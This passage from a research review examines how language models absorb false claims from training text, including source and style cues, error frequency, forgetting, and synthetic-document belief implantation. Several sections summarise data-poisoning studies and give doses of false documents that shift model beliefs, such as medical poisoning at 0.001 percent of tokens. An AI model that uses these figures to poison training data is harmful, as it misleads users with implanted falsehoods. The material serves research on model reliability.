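But conflict cannot be the whole explanation. In the second stage of the experiment with random tags, each string had only one definition, and the tag still affected how well the model learned it. Li and colleagues also trained models on one style at a time, with no contradictions, and the models learned the facts faster and ended with higher accuracy when the style was that of a newspaper or scientific text. Synthetic document fine-tuning does involve conflict, since many of the implanted claims contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

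The number of documents may matter more. Li and colleagues gave the model five biographies for each version of a person's life, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for one claim. When so many documents support the same claim, a model may learn it so firmly that a cue worth ten points between closely matched claims no longer has a visible effect.

The experiments also varied different cues. An invented tag or a made-up newspaper has no reputation until the training data gives it a track record, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever reputation real institutions had acquired in pretraining. The cue the studies come closest to sharing is how formal or technical the language is, and their results on it point in the same direction. An experiment that varied one cue with and without a rival claim, at several doses, could separate these explanations.

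For the soda figure, the head-to-head experiments are probably the better guide, because a few hundred posts are very little training text and they conflict with texts that describe the question as open.

### Style and source in the prompt

Far more studies put a claim in the prompt and test whether the model repeats it. These studies show little about what a model learns in training, but they can better isolate the effect of each cue, such as a confident or scholarly tone.

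*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) supports the idea that source cues affect models more when documents conflict. It gave models documents about invented subjects, written in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan, each with a matching web address. It told the models to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy. When the only relevant document was a dubious one, every model still repeated its figure more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so nearly every time. When a reputable document gave a slightly different figure, the models were much better at choosing the reputable figure. The same models could rank the sources sensibly when asked, so they were able to identify the dubious document but mostly rejected it only when they had an alternative.

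The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the ones that reasoned before answering did better, so current models may be more careful. The models made more mistakes with pairs of real news articles, whose styles were more alike. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that obvious differences in style had helped the models.

To isolate the named source, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed style altogether. They presented conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events as two plain tables, and measured how far the probability of an answer moved when each table gained a source:

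source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

The sources were also invented, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the results. All 13 open models favoured a table with any source, even a random username, over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. An academic title made only a slight difference, and repeating a claim from a weaker source could reverse the ranking. So when a model answers, a claim without a source is at a disadvantage against a rival with one. The closest comparison for training is by Slocum and colleagues, who found that removing every name changed nothing.

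Technical vocabulary has a less direct effect, in that it can change which speaker a model finds more credible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) asked six models to rate the credibility of meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People rate such statements higher when they come from a scientist, but the models rated them higher when they came from the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format. Guan then replaced the New Age terms with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The statements were still meaningless, but the models now rated them higher when they came from the physicist in ten of the twelve combinations.

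The physicist's ratings rose by at most 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, while the spiritual leader's fell by between 0.40 and 4.60 points. The technical terms mainly lowered the ratings of the speaker they did not suit. The experiment used only two statements of each type, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is. It also suggests that the phrase "elevates fasting serum insulin" might not help a post much if the rest of the thread is plainly a chat among dieters.

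A stated record of accuracy has surprisingly little influence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions along with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Hints from a professor moved the answers most, but hints from "my friend" and "my dog" also moved them, by almost equal amounts. The team then told two of the models how often a source was right. With four options, a source that is correct with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by:

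3r ÷ (1 − r)

A source that is right 25 percent of the time is guessing, and the formula gives 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. It gives 57 at 95 percent and about 0.16 at 5 percent, so moving from the worse source to the better one should multiply the odds by about 360. In Qwen 3.5 2B the odds rose about fourfold, and in Gemma 4 E2B they rose by half. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as never right. They moved firmly away only when the hint itself was that the answer was *not* X. These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may give more weight to a source's record.

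An older study comes closest to testing tone in both prompts and training. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, wrote false statements such as "water itself is highly toxic" into Twitter posts, blog posts, news reports and research papers. With one of these texts in the prompt, three models gave fewer correct answers with each step from Twitter to research paper. The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, Alpaca, on the texts. A single text in the prompt cut Alpaca's accuracy from 81.1 to 39.4 percent, while training on 1,846 texts cut it to between 56.9 and 67.5 percent, depending on the method. The published training results combine all four styles, so they don't show whether a scholarly tone helps a model learn a false claim.

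In the same study, labelling a text as "from your enemy" generally made ChatGPT less likely to adopt its opinion, but the label made no significant difference when the text was written like a research paper.

Studies of medical misinformation are closer to the subject of the soda thread. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a paper on models' susceptibility to misinformation, cites a benchmark by Omar and colleagues that covers medical misinformation in both clinical notes and social media. The comparison matters in practice because hospitals and patients give models both types of text. But clinical notes and social media posts differ in format, vocabulary and implied author, so a difference in results would show which setting is riskier but not which of these cues is responsible.

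### Hedging in training text

No published experiment appears to change only the hedging in training text and then measure what a model learns. This is a serious gap because unhedged confidence is the most obvious feature of these posts.

The training loss suggests that a model will learn a figure whether or not it is hedged. If one post reads "diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent" and another reads "diet soda might raise insulin by 23 percent", both train the model to make "23 percent" more likely after words about diet soda and insulin. The hedge does not reduce the loss on the figure or make the training procedure learn less from it, but it does change the context in which the model learns the figure. A model trained on the hedged post could repeat the number with the "might", or it could learn the link between soda and 23 percent and lose the hedge. A hedge that follows the figure,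 such as "but I'm not sure", can't affect how the model learns the figure from that post, and neither can a source cited at the end.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the closest thing to a test of wording in a footnote. In a small experiment, they fine-tuned a model on statements that a random string "is" or "is not" a certain famous person, without the earlier training on reliable and unreliable tags. The model made more use of the "is" statements when asked who the string stood for, but the wording made no clear difference when it was asked about details, such as the country where the person had lived. Denying a link is much stronger than hedging it, so a "might" could easily have less effect than an "is not". But this evidence comes from a side experiment on one artificial task.

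Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise a set of poor-quality documents in several ways. They found that stating the false claim more clearly and directly substantially increased belief in it, while making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect. However, vague documents are not the same as hedged ones, and a more direct revision may also state the claim more often, so the increase could come from repetition rather than tone.

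If developers have a language model rewrite their web text before training, hedges can also change at that stage. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) documents that models distort the certainty of claims when they rewrite text, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. A careful "might" in a forum post could therefore reach the corpus as a plain statement of fact, and the author's tone would then matter less than how the model rewrites the post. The cause is not settled, but one possibility is that models learn the conventions of each type of writing and apply them whatever the original said. The study also cites earlier work in which models came to prefer confident phrasing after training on human ratings, but that work involved answering questions, not rewriting.

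### Labelling text with its source

Since models can learn from a source label, developers could supply one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes putting each page's web address at the start of its text during pretraining. A final phase leaves the addresses out so the model also works on text without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites a 33 percent gain in training speed from this method.

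Tests that replaced the addresses with scrambled codes indicate that an address mainly serves to group documents from the same source, rather than to mark a site as respectable. This fits the experiment with random tags, where a meaningless string was enough once it marked out a group with a consistent record. Adding a suitable address to the prompt also changes how a finished model responds.

Training with labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, whose rules the researchers knew exactly, and found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts and better on longer ones. A model that has relied on labels gets less practice at inferring a document's type from the text alone, and a short prompt gives it little to go on. This matters for health questions because most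 are short and users don't begin them with a web address.

This work is mainly about training speed and general performance, so it remains unclear whether labels would reduce the learning of false claims. If every thread began with the forum's address, a model might learn that the forum often contradicts other sites, and then learn less from all of it. It might equally learn the soda figure in full and associate it with the address, and the outcome would then depend on the final phase of training, which has no labels. A label for a whole site would also apply equally to the invented figure, the careful explanations that made developers want forum text, and the reply in which the poster admits to making the number up.

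## When training texts contradict each other, why does the correct answer often win?

The web contains wrong answers to most questions people ask, and nobody labels them as wrong before training. Models still answer many of these questions correctly. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Correct claims may be more common, or they may agree better with the rest of the corpus. Errors may vary, so that no single error is as common as the truth. A model may also learn to recognise types of author who tend to be right or wrong. These explanations have different implications for the soda figure, which is rare and invented but takes the same form wherever people repeat it.

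### Frequency

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested how the number of pages containing an answer affects a model's accuracy. The researchers searched 97 million educational web pages for answers to about 14,000 questions, then tested small models that had trained only on such pages. Models of about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions that more than 50 pages answered as on questions that one to five pages answered. Models with 561 million parameters answered almost nothing correctly, however common the right answer was. The researchers counted only pages with the right answer, so their results don't show what happens when wrong answers compete with it.

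How often something appears in training text also leaves much unexplained. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during pretraining and found that models forgot some that had recently appeared over a thousand times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, such as vegetables. The models' top answer was the category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 categories. For example, they overwhelmingly chose "carrot" over "potato", although "potato" is the more common word. No vegetable is the correct answer, so this departure from word frequency is not evidence that models prefer the truth.

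### Scattered errors

A correct answer can win even when most people are wrong, provided they make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text by 100 simulated experts about an invented world. Each expert was correct on 20 percent of the facts and wrong at random on the rest. The model was right over 80 percent of the time when it always chose its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed close to 20 percent when it drew answers according to their probabilities. It had given the correct answers probabilities that roughly matched their frequency in the text, so choosing the most probable answer worked like a vote in which the most common answer wins.

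*Transcendence* (2024) contains a proof for the simplest case, a single expert who sometimes answers at random. The effect had already been found in image classifiers. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and still reached over 90 percent accuracy. They then made some wrong labels more common than others. The classifiers still performed well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one, but performance dropped when one wrong label became about as common as the correct one.

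Errors that follow a pattern harm learning more than random errors do. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models still learned addition when up to 80 percent of their training data had random answers. They did worse when trained on their own mistakes, which followed patterns, than on data with as many random mistakes.

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. In another experiment, they had the simulated experts write more about facts they tended to know. The model could then become highly accurate even though each expert knew little overall. This would help less with diet soda and insulin, because people who have never read a study on the subject still write about it.

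### Types of author

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model groups authors by shared features, such as formal style, and infers from a prompt which group to imitate. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Human raters then judged 58 percent of its answers to other, unrelated questions truthful, up from 32 percent. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 7 percent, and training on ordinary quiz questions did not raise it.

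The model could not have learned the new answers from the unrelated training questions, so something more general must have changed. But that change could have been a habit of answering "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, the model improved only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations attributed to invented authors, in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some authors were reliable across all operators, the model applied what it had learned about an author's reliability to an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was right about a different set of operators, it did not do so consistently. Simple classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whoever the author was, which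 suggests that the model computed both and then selected one.

Other evidence suggests that a losing answer can remain in the model. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on contradictory biographies. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in one answer rose until about layer 40, then fell as the rival answer gained probability. In a copy trained without the contradictions, confidence stayed high. The researchers suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts, although their interventions were much less effective on facts about real people and events.

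Recognising unreliable authors could also help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that false statements tend to appear together, so a model that has noticed one can better predict the next. When they put two false statements before a sentence, Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true statements. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster on the web is weaker. In news articles, pairs of events labelled as certainly false occurred about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels show whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as false.

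In their simplified model, "true" also just means the most frequent answer. If web text works the same way, a language model could treat a widespread error as true and a rare correction as false. As Ahdritz and Kleiman note, pretraining text usually carries no information about its source, so a model has to infer the type of author mainly from style. Once a website copies the soda figure into a tidy list of diet tips, most signs of its origin are gone.

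### Testing correctness at equal frequency

True claims on the web may be at once more frequent, better written and more consistent than false ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) held frequency and style constant to test whether next-token training by itself favours correct answers. Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and trained models from scratch on one correct and one wrong worked solution to each.

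In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. For example, the rule might expand a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac.

Most earlier studies compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This pairwise test is biased whenever a problem can have several wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 15 and five wrong answers are possible, all equally likely. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The correct answer then wins every comparison, although the model gives half its probability to errors. Krestnikov instead adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

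share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all false answers)

The model that copies frequencies has a share of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. The table adds two hypothetical models that also win every pairwise comparison.

| Invented model | Correct answer | Each of five wrong answers | Pairwise wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies frequencies | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 50% |
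| Favours the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.08 | 5 of 5 | 60% |
| Favours errors as a group | 0.25 | 0.15 | 5 of 5 | 25% |

A single consistent false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. A model that copies frequencies would give the correct and wrong answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the pairwise test would show no preference. The same model would therefore appear to favor correct answers when the errors are scattered, but not when they are consistent.

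Krestnikov's results show how much the choice of measure matters. A share of 50 percent means no preference.

| Parameters | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct answer 59.0 percent of the probability, a much smaller advantage than the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models did not favor correct answers. Small models also give probability to wrong answers that weren't in their training data, so their low shares don't mean that they favored the errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters trained on no errors scored only 64.1 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for the largest.

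In a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the largest model scored 59.4 percent, and the preference for correct solutions was already present at 12 million parameters. The evidence is therefore stronger for an advantage at 86 million parameters than for the size at which it begins.

No model in the table preferred the correct answer when it competed with a single false rule. The correct answer's shares fell slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were shorter on average, which made them more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

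How errors are divided among different wrong answers still affects what a model writes. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next token, the one trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, compared with 35.5 percent for the one trained on errors that followed a consistent rule. Some of this gap may come from the majority effect that Abreu and colleagues found, since a correct answer can become the most probable one without its own probability rising.

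### Why compression remains unproven

Krestnikov started from the idea that training resembles compression. Lowering the average loss is mathematically equivalent to finding a shorter code for the text. A model can store the rules of algebra once and use them for every correct solution, but it has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule takes about as much information to store as the true one, so compression should give the true rule little or no advantage. By the same reasoning, the more information a false system takes to describe, the less probability the model should give it relative to the truth.

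Two experiments failed to support that last prediction. In one, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules per type of problem from one to ten and chose among them at random. Pairwise wins for the correct answer rose from 47 to 90 percent, but its share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. An early version of the paper presented the jump in pairwise wins as its main evidence for compression. Krestnikov withdrew that claim because the jump came from dividing the same probability among more wrong answers.

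The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication that added a number from a fixed table. Longer tables take more information to store, so the correct answer's share should have grown with the length of the table. It did grow when compared with only the wrong answer in the corpus, from 55.6 percent with one number in the table to 71.8 percent with 64, but it fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when compared with every answer the table could produce. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over several wrong answers, which raised the correct answer's share in the first comparison.

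The one-number version also complicates the main result, because it shows that a consistent error does not always compete equally with the truth. Its error followed a single rule, yet the correct answer held more than half the probability at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

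### When the model can predict the error

Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems they had not seen. In one corpus, the wrong answers were random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets the false solution used, so a model could learn to predict the error.

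At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9 percent when errors were random and 43.4 percent when they were predictable. The share was about 49 percent when two or three digits determined the error, which made the error harder to learn. Models with over a billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and predictable errors.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1 percent of the probability when compared only with the false answer the rule selected, so a share below 50 percent does not mean that the models preferred that false answer. Much of the probability not assigned to the correct answer went to other wrong answers. The models may have been less sure of the correct answer, but Krestnikov did not keep the data needed to check. The two corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn from. The result supports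 a link between predictable errors and a smaller share for the correct answer, but it does not show that models come to prefer a learnable falsehood.

### A fabricated claim that always takes the same form

Random errors are less likely to beat the correct answer because they divide the false answer's probability among many alternatives. This doesn't happen with the soda figure if every post says "23 percent". Krestnikov found that once a consistent error was also more common than the truth, the smallest model preferred the false solution in most pairs. It did so in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of solutions were false, and in 90 percent when 80 percent were.

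For the soda figure, the majority that matters is the majority of texts that answer the same question. Careful texts rarely give a number, so a few hundred posts could supply the most common figure, even if they are too few for a model to learn it reliably.

This can get worse when the correct answer can be worded in several ways. "Researchers disagree" and "nobody knows" can split the probability between them, leaving "23 percent" as the most likely single answer. A capable model may recognise that the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but these experiments scored exact answers and did not test whether recognising this protects the model.

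If posters misremember the exact figure as 20, 25 or 32 percent when they repeat the claim, no single number may dominate. But every version still implies that diet soda raises insulin, so a model could learn that unsupported effect without learning the number.

Correct answers could gain an advantage when false ones conflict with other text. Krestnikov added checks to some problems so that a consistent false rule would clash with other calculations. The correct solution then won 60.5 to 70.9 percent of pairwise comparisons, depending on model size, compared with about half without the checks. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this experiment, so part of the gain may come from the bias of pairwise tests. The claim that vaccines cause autism has many consequences that other texts can contradict, while an obscure figure about soda has few.

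### From mathematics to disputed science

Correct answers in mathematics have an advantage over many scientific facts because they follow from shared rules. A model that learns the rules of algebra can solve new problems, but it cannot work out a measured effect on insulin from general rules. If part of the preference for correct solutions comes from these shared rules, it may be weaker for isolated findings. Scientific facts that follow from well-known principles may be closer to Krestnikov's problems.

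Krestnikov also altered the names of people, places and other entities in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version, each name always had the same replacement, so "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on a mix of altered and original text scored the original paragraph above its altered version in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs. This extends the result for consistent errors to ordinary prose, but under unusual conditions. The altered paragraphs made up half the corpus and were consistent with one another, while a single invented figure contradicts the surrounding science and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

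The version with random replacements reveals little, because there were too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities. Even in a simpler test with one replaced name, there were an average of 2,764 wrong alternatives. A model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct text only 5.6 percent of the total probability, so the measure could not detect a preference. Forum posts would be even harder to test this way, since people can phrase a false claim in many ways.

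Model size and later training also limit the comparison. On unseen problems, the preference for truth over random errors was clear only in the larger models, which used a newer design. A 413-million-parameter model of the older design scored 51.2 percent, too close to 50 percent to show whether size or design was responsible. None of the models was instruction-tuned, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

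Open scientific questions raise a more basic problem, because the formula requires one correct answer and experts have not agreed on one. Krestnikov lists competing systems of real-world knowledge among the subjects that remain untested.

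## How many repetitions does it take, and how deep does the belief go?

A false claim can compete with a true one only if the model retains it. The soda figure would appear a few hundred times at most among trillions of tokens, so billions of unrelated tokens would separate one appearance from the next. Researchers have measured how much a model learns from each appearance of a fact and how fast it forgets. They have also tested how firmly a model holds a false claim after far greater exposure to it.

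### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts through the pretraining of OLMo, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. They resumed pretraining partly trained models and inserted the passages into the ordinary data. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some ten times in paraphrased form, and some only once. Repeated passages appeared every 100 steps, where a step is one update of the weights after about 4 million tokens.

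At each step the researchers measured the log probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences were copied from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some combined several of its facts. Each exposure to the passage raised the log probability almost immediately, most for the copied sentences and least for those that combined facts. The gain then shrank as the model trained on other text.

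Suppose a model has a 1 percent probability of answering "23 percent" to a question about soda and insulin, and each post multiplies that probability by 1.1. Ten posts in quick succession would raise it to 2.6 percent. If the model lost each gain before the next post, the probability would keep falling back to 1 percent, however many posts there were.

The loss was fast at first and then slowed down. It roughly followed this rule:

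share of the gain retained ≈ 1 − a × log₁₀(steps since the last exposure)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, each tenfold increase in training steps after exposure erased between 14 and 26 percent of the original gain. At a rate of 20 percent, the model keeps 80 percent of the gain after 10 steps, 40 percent after 1,000 and nothing after 100,000, or about 420 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues estimated that the whole gain would disappear after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the test and the stage of training. They tracked the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so these estimates extend far beyond the data.

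If the estimates are right, a model never builds up knowledge of a fact that appears less often than this. Two hundred soda posts spread evenly over Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would be about 30 billion tokens apart, which is close enough for their effects to accumulate. But if only eight survived the filters, as the estimates for web comments suggest, they would be about 740 billion tokens apart, and the model would probably forget most or all of each post before reading the next. The limit also depends on training choices such as batch size. When Chang and colleagues used batches one sixteenth the size, the model was estimated to forget a fact completely after only 2 to 9 billion tokens.

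Identical copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases at first, but that gain faded faster, and by the end of the measurements the two gains were about equal. Deduplication therefore mostly removes the kind of repetition with the less lasting effect.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model. But a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion. Commercial models have far more than 7 billion parameters, so they may learn rarer claims.

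### What 40,000 documents can do

A model can assign a higher probability to one phrase without forming a belief that affects its other answers. Slocum and colleagues tested for such beliefs by training Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, on one false claim at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. The 24 claims fell into four classes of plausibility. The last column of the table shows the result of a strict test of the model's internal activations, explained below.

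| Class | Claims | Example | Could a strict probe tell the claims from true ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Only 2 of 5 |
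| Events after the data ended | 5 | A 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | No |

Models used the implanted claims in tasks that did not ask about them. One of the subtle falsehoods was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, a pattern supposedly discovered by a Dr. Elena Marconi in 2018. The researchers asked the trained model to improve a failing trading program. They told it that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentages, but did not mention Fibonacci or Marconi. The model built its plan around the false theory, cited Marconi's nonexistent research and wrote the ratios into the code. Models used what they had been taught in most tasks of this type, except when the claims were egregious. They also answered in line with the claims when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although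 all the training documents were in English.

The model also kept believing most of the claims when challenged. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly. In debates with a second model, the trained model often defended the claim with details from its training documents. Its belief in egregious claims was weaker. For example, it could identify the inverse cube law as an error in a text.

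Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, on six of the claims and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. None of the four ways of extending the reasoning consistently reduced the model's belief in the claims, and the model changed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained such models to question their own knowledge. Newer models may do this better.

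A claim in the prompt had a much shallower effect. Given a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), the untrained model also applied false claims in related tasks, but it often abandoned them when challenged. So a model that finds the soda figure through a web search may repeat it as readily as one that learned it in training, but be much easier to talk out of it.

The evidence from inside the models is mixed. The ordinary probe for true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For the stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true claims from false ones across many subjects, including the implanted ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. These probes identified the egregious and subtle claims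 as false but missed most of the invented events.

The model may still have believed the subtle claims. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, and the probes may have picked up such differences in wording. To look for disbelief more directly, Sutradhar and Roger trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, then used a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when these models processed other false claims, but were about as rare for the implanted claim as for true facts.

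The subtle falsehoods are the closest match to contested science. Besides the claims about concrete and traders, they include claims that children dream only in black and white until age three or four, that bedrock would rebound at 15 metres a year if the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, and that all large neural networks converge on equivalent solutions. Each sounds like a finding a non-specialist would have no reason to doubt. But all five are false rather than disputed, and the judge skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores would not show whether training made a model more or less cautious. On an open question such as soda and insulin, a loss of caution could be the main harm.

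### Number and variety of documents

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, belief in the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff was already strong when the researchers asked the models directly. More documents continued to strengthen belief in the egregious claims and to raise scores on the harder test in which a model compares a true and a false account.

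In another experiment, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents more often. For plausible claims, this worked about as well as using more distinct documents. For one egregious claim, about a supposedly common programming practice, belief fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore better read as a number of exposures than as a number of separate authors.

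The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety barely affected answers to direct questions, but it made models much more likely to apply the claim in other tasks. If forum users only repeat that soda raises insulin by 23 percent, a model might learn to give the figure without using it when it plans a diet. Recipes, news stories and clinic leaflets that all assumed the figure would have a deeper effect.

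Agreement among the documents mattered too. Belief rose substantially when the researchers had Claude edit a set of poor documents to remove details that clashed with the shared story. A model would probably believe a figure less strongly if the forum users repeating it misremembered it or disagreed about its cause.

### Prior plausibility

A claim's plausibility to the model before training helped predict how well training would instill belief in it. Slocum and colleagues found that the model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were a poor predictor. The probability the model gave the false option in two-choice questions was a better one. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in results on most belief tests (r² near 0.6).

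Part of that relationship comes from the measurement itself, because the researchers scored how well a model's final answers fitted the claim, not how much the answers had changed. Some of the false events were set after the model's cutoff, and the model already leaned towards them before it was trained on the claims, so those claims started with a high score. The relationship also rests on only 24 claims, nine of which the researchers chose because they were absurd.

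Even so, it suggests that a model would need many more repetitions to believe that vaccines cause autism than to believe the soda figure, because it has often seen the vaccine claim denied and few texts contradict the soda figure.

### False claims mixed with other text

Two other experiments resemble training on web text more closely than synthetic document fine-tuning does, because they add misinformation to ordinary pretraining text or mix false statements with correct ones.

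Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, pretrained models on The Pile, an open corpus, after replacing part of it with false medical articles of about 600 tokens each. Their best-known result, as the 2026 review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* reports it, is that misinformation in 0.001 percent of training tokens made a model more likely to write medically harmful text. For their 1.3-billion-parameter models, which trained on 31.4 billion tokens, that share is about 314,000 tokens, or some 520 articles. For their 4-billion-parameter models, which trained on 104.7 billion tokens, it is about a million tokens, or some 1,750 articles.

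This dose is well below what Slocum and colleagues needed, but the two experiments measured different things. Alber and colleagues had their models continue phrases such as "side effects of" followed by a medical term, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand for possible harm. Any false statement could make a passage count as harmful, and they didn't test whether the models would defend the statement or apply it elsewhere. The result is good evidence that a small amount of misinformation can make a model's writing on a medical topic worse, but weaker evidence of how many articles it would take to teach a model one particular falsehood.

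In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text in which they varied the balance between true and false statements. They used continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a smaller body of text. The text covered only 52 well-known facts, such as the fastest animal and the atomic number of gold, in styles ranging from forum posts to academic prose. Each fact had one false alternative, such as "tiger" for "cheetah".

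| Share of passages with the false answer | How often the models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models gave the false answer in only about a third of cases. They had learned the correct answers in pretraining, which probably made those answers more likely. The paper's abstract conflicts with this result, because it reports a false-answer rate above 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent false text.

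When all the passages were false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their settings of four passages per step and up to 256 tokens per passage allow up to about a million. If every fact appeared equally often, the model had read about 77 false passages per fact by then. In the run with 10 percent false text, the model had read about 92 false passages and 830 correct ones per fact by the end, and it rarely gave the false answer. A similar number of false passages had very different effects depending on how much correct text accompanied them.

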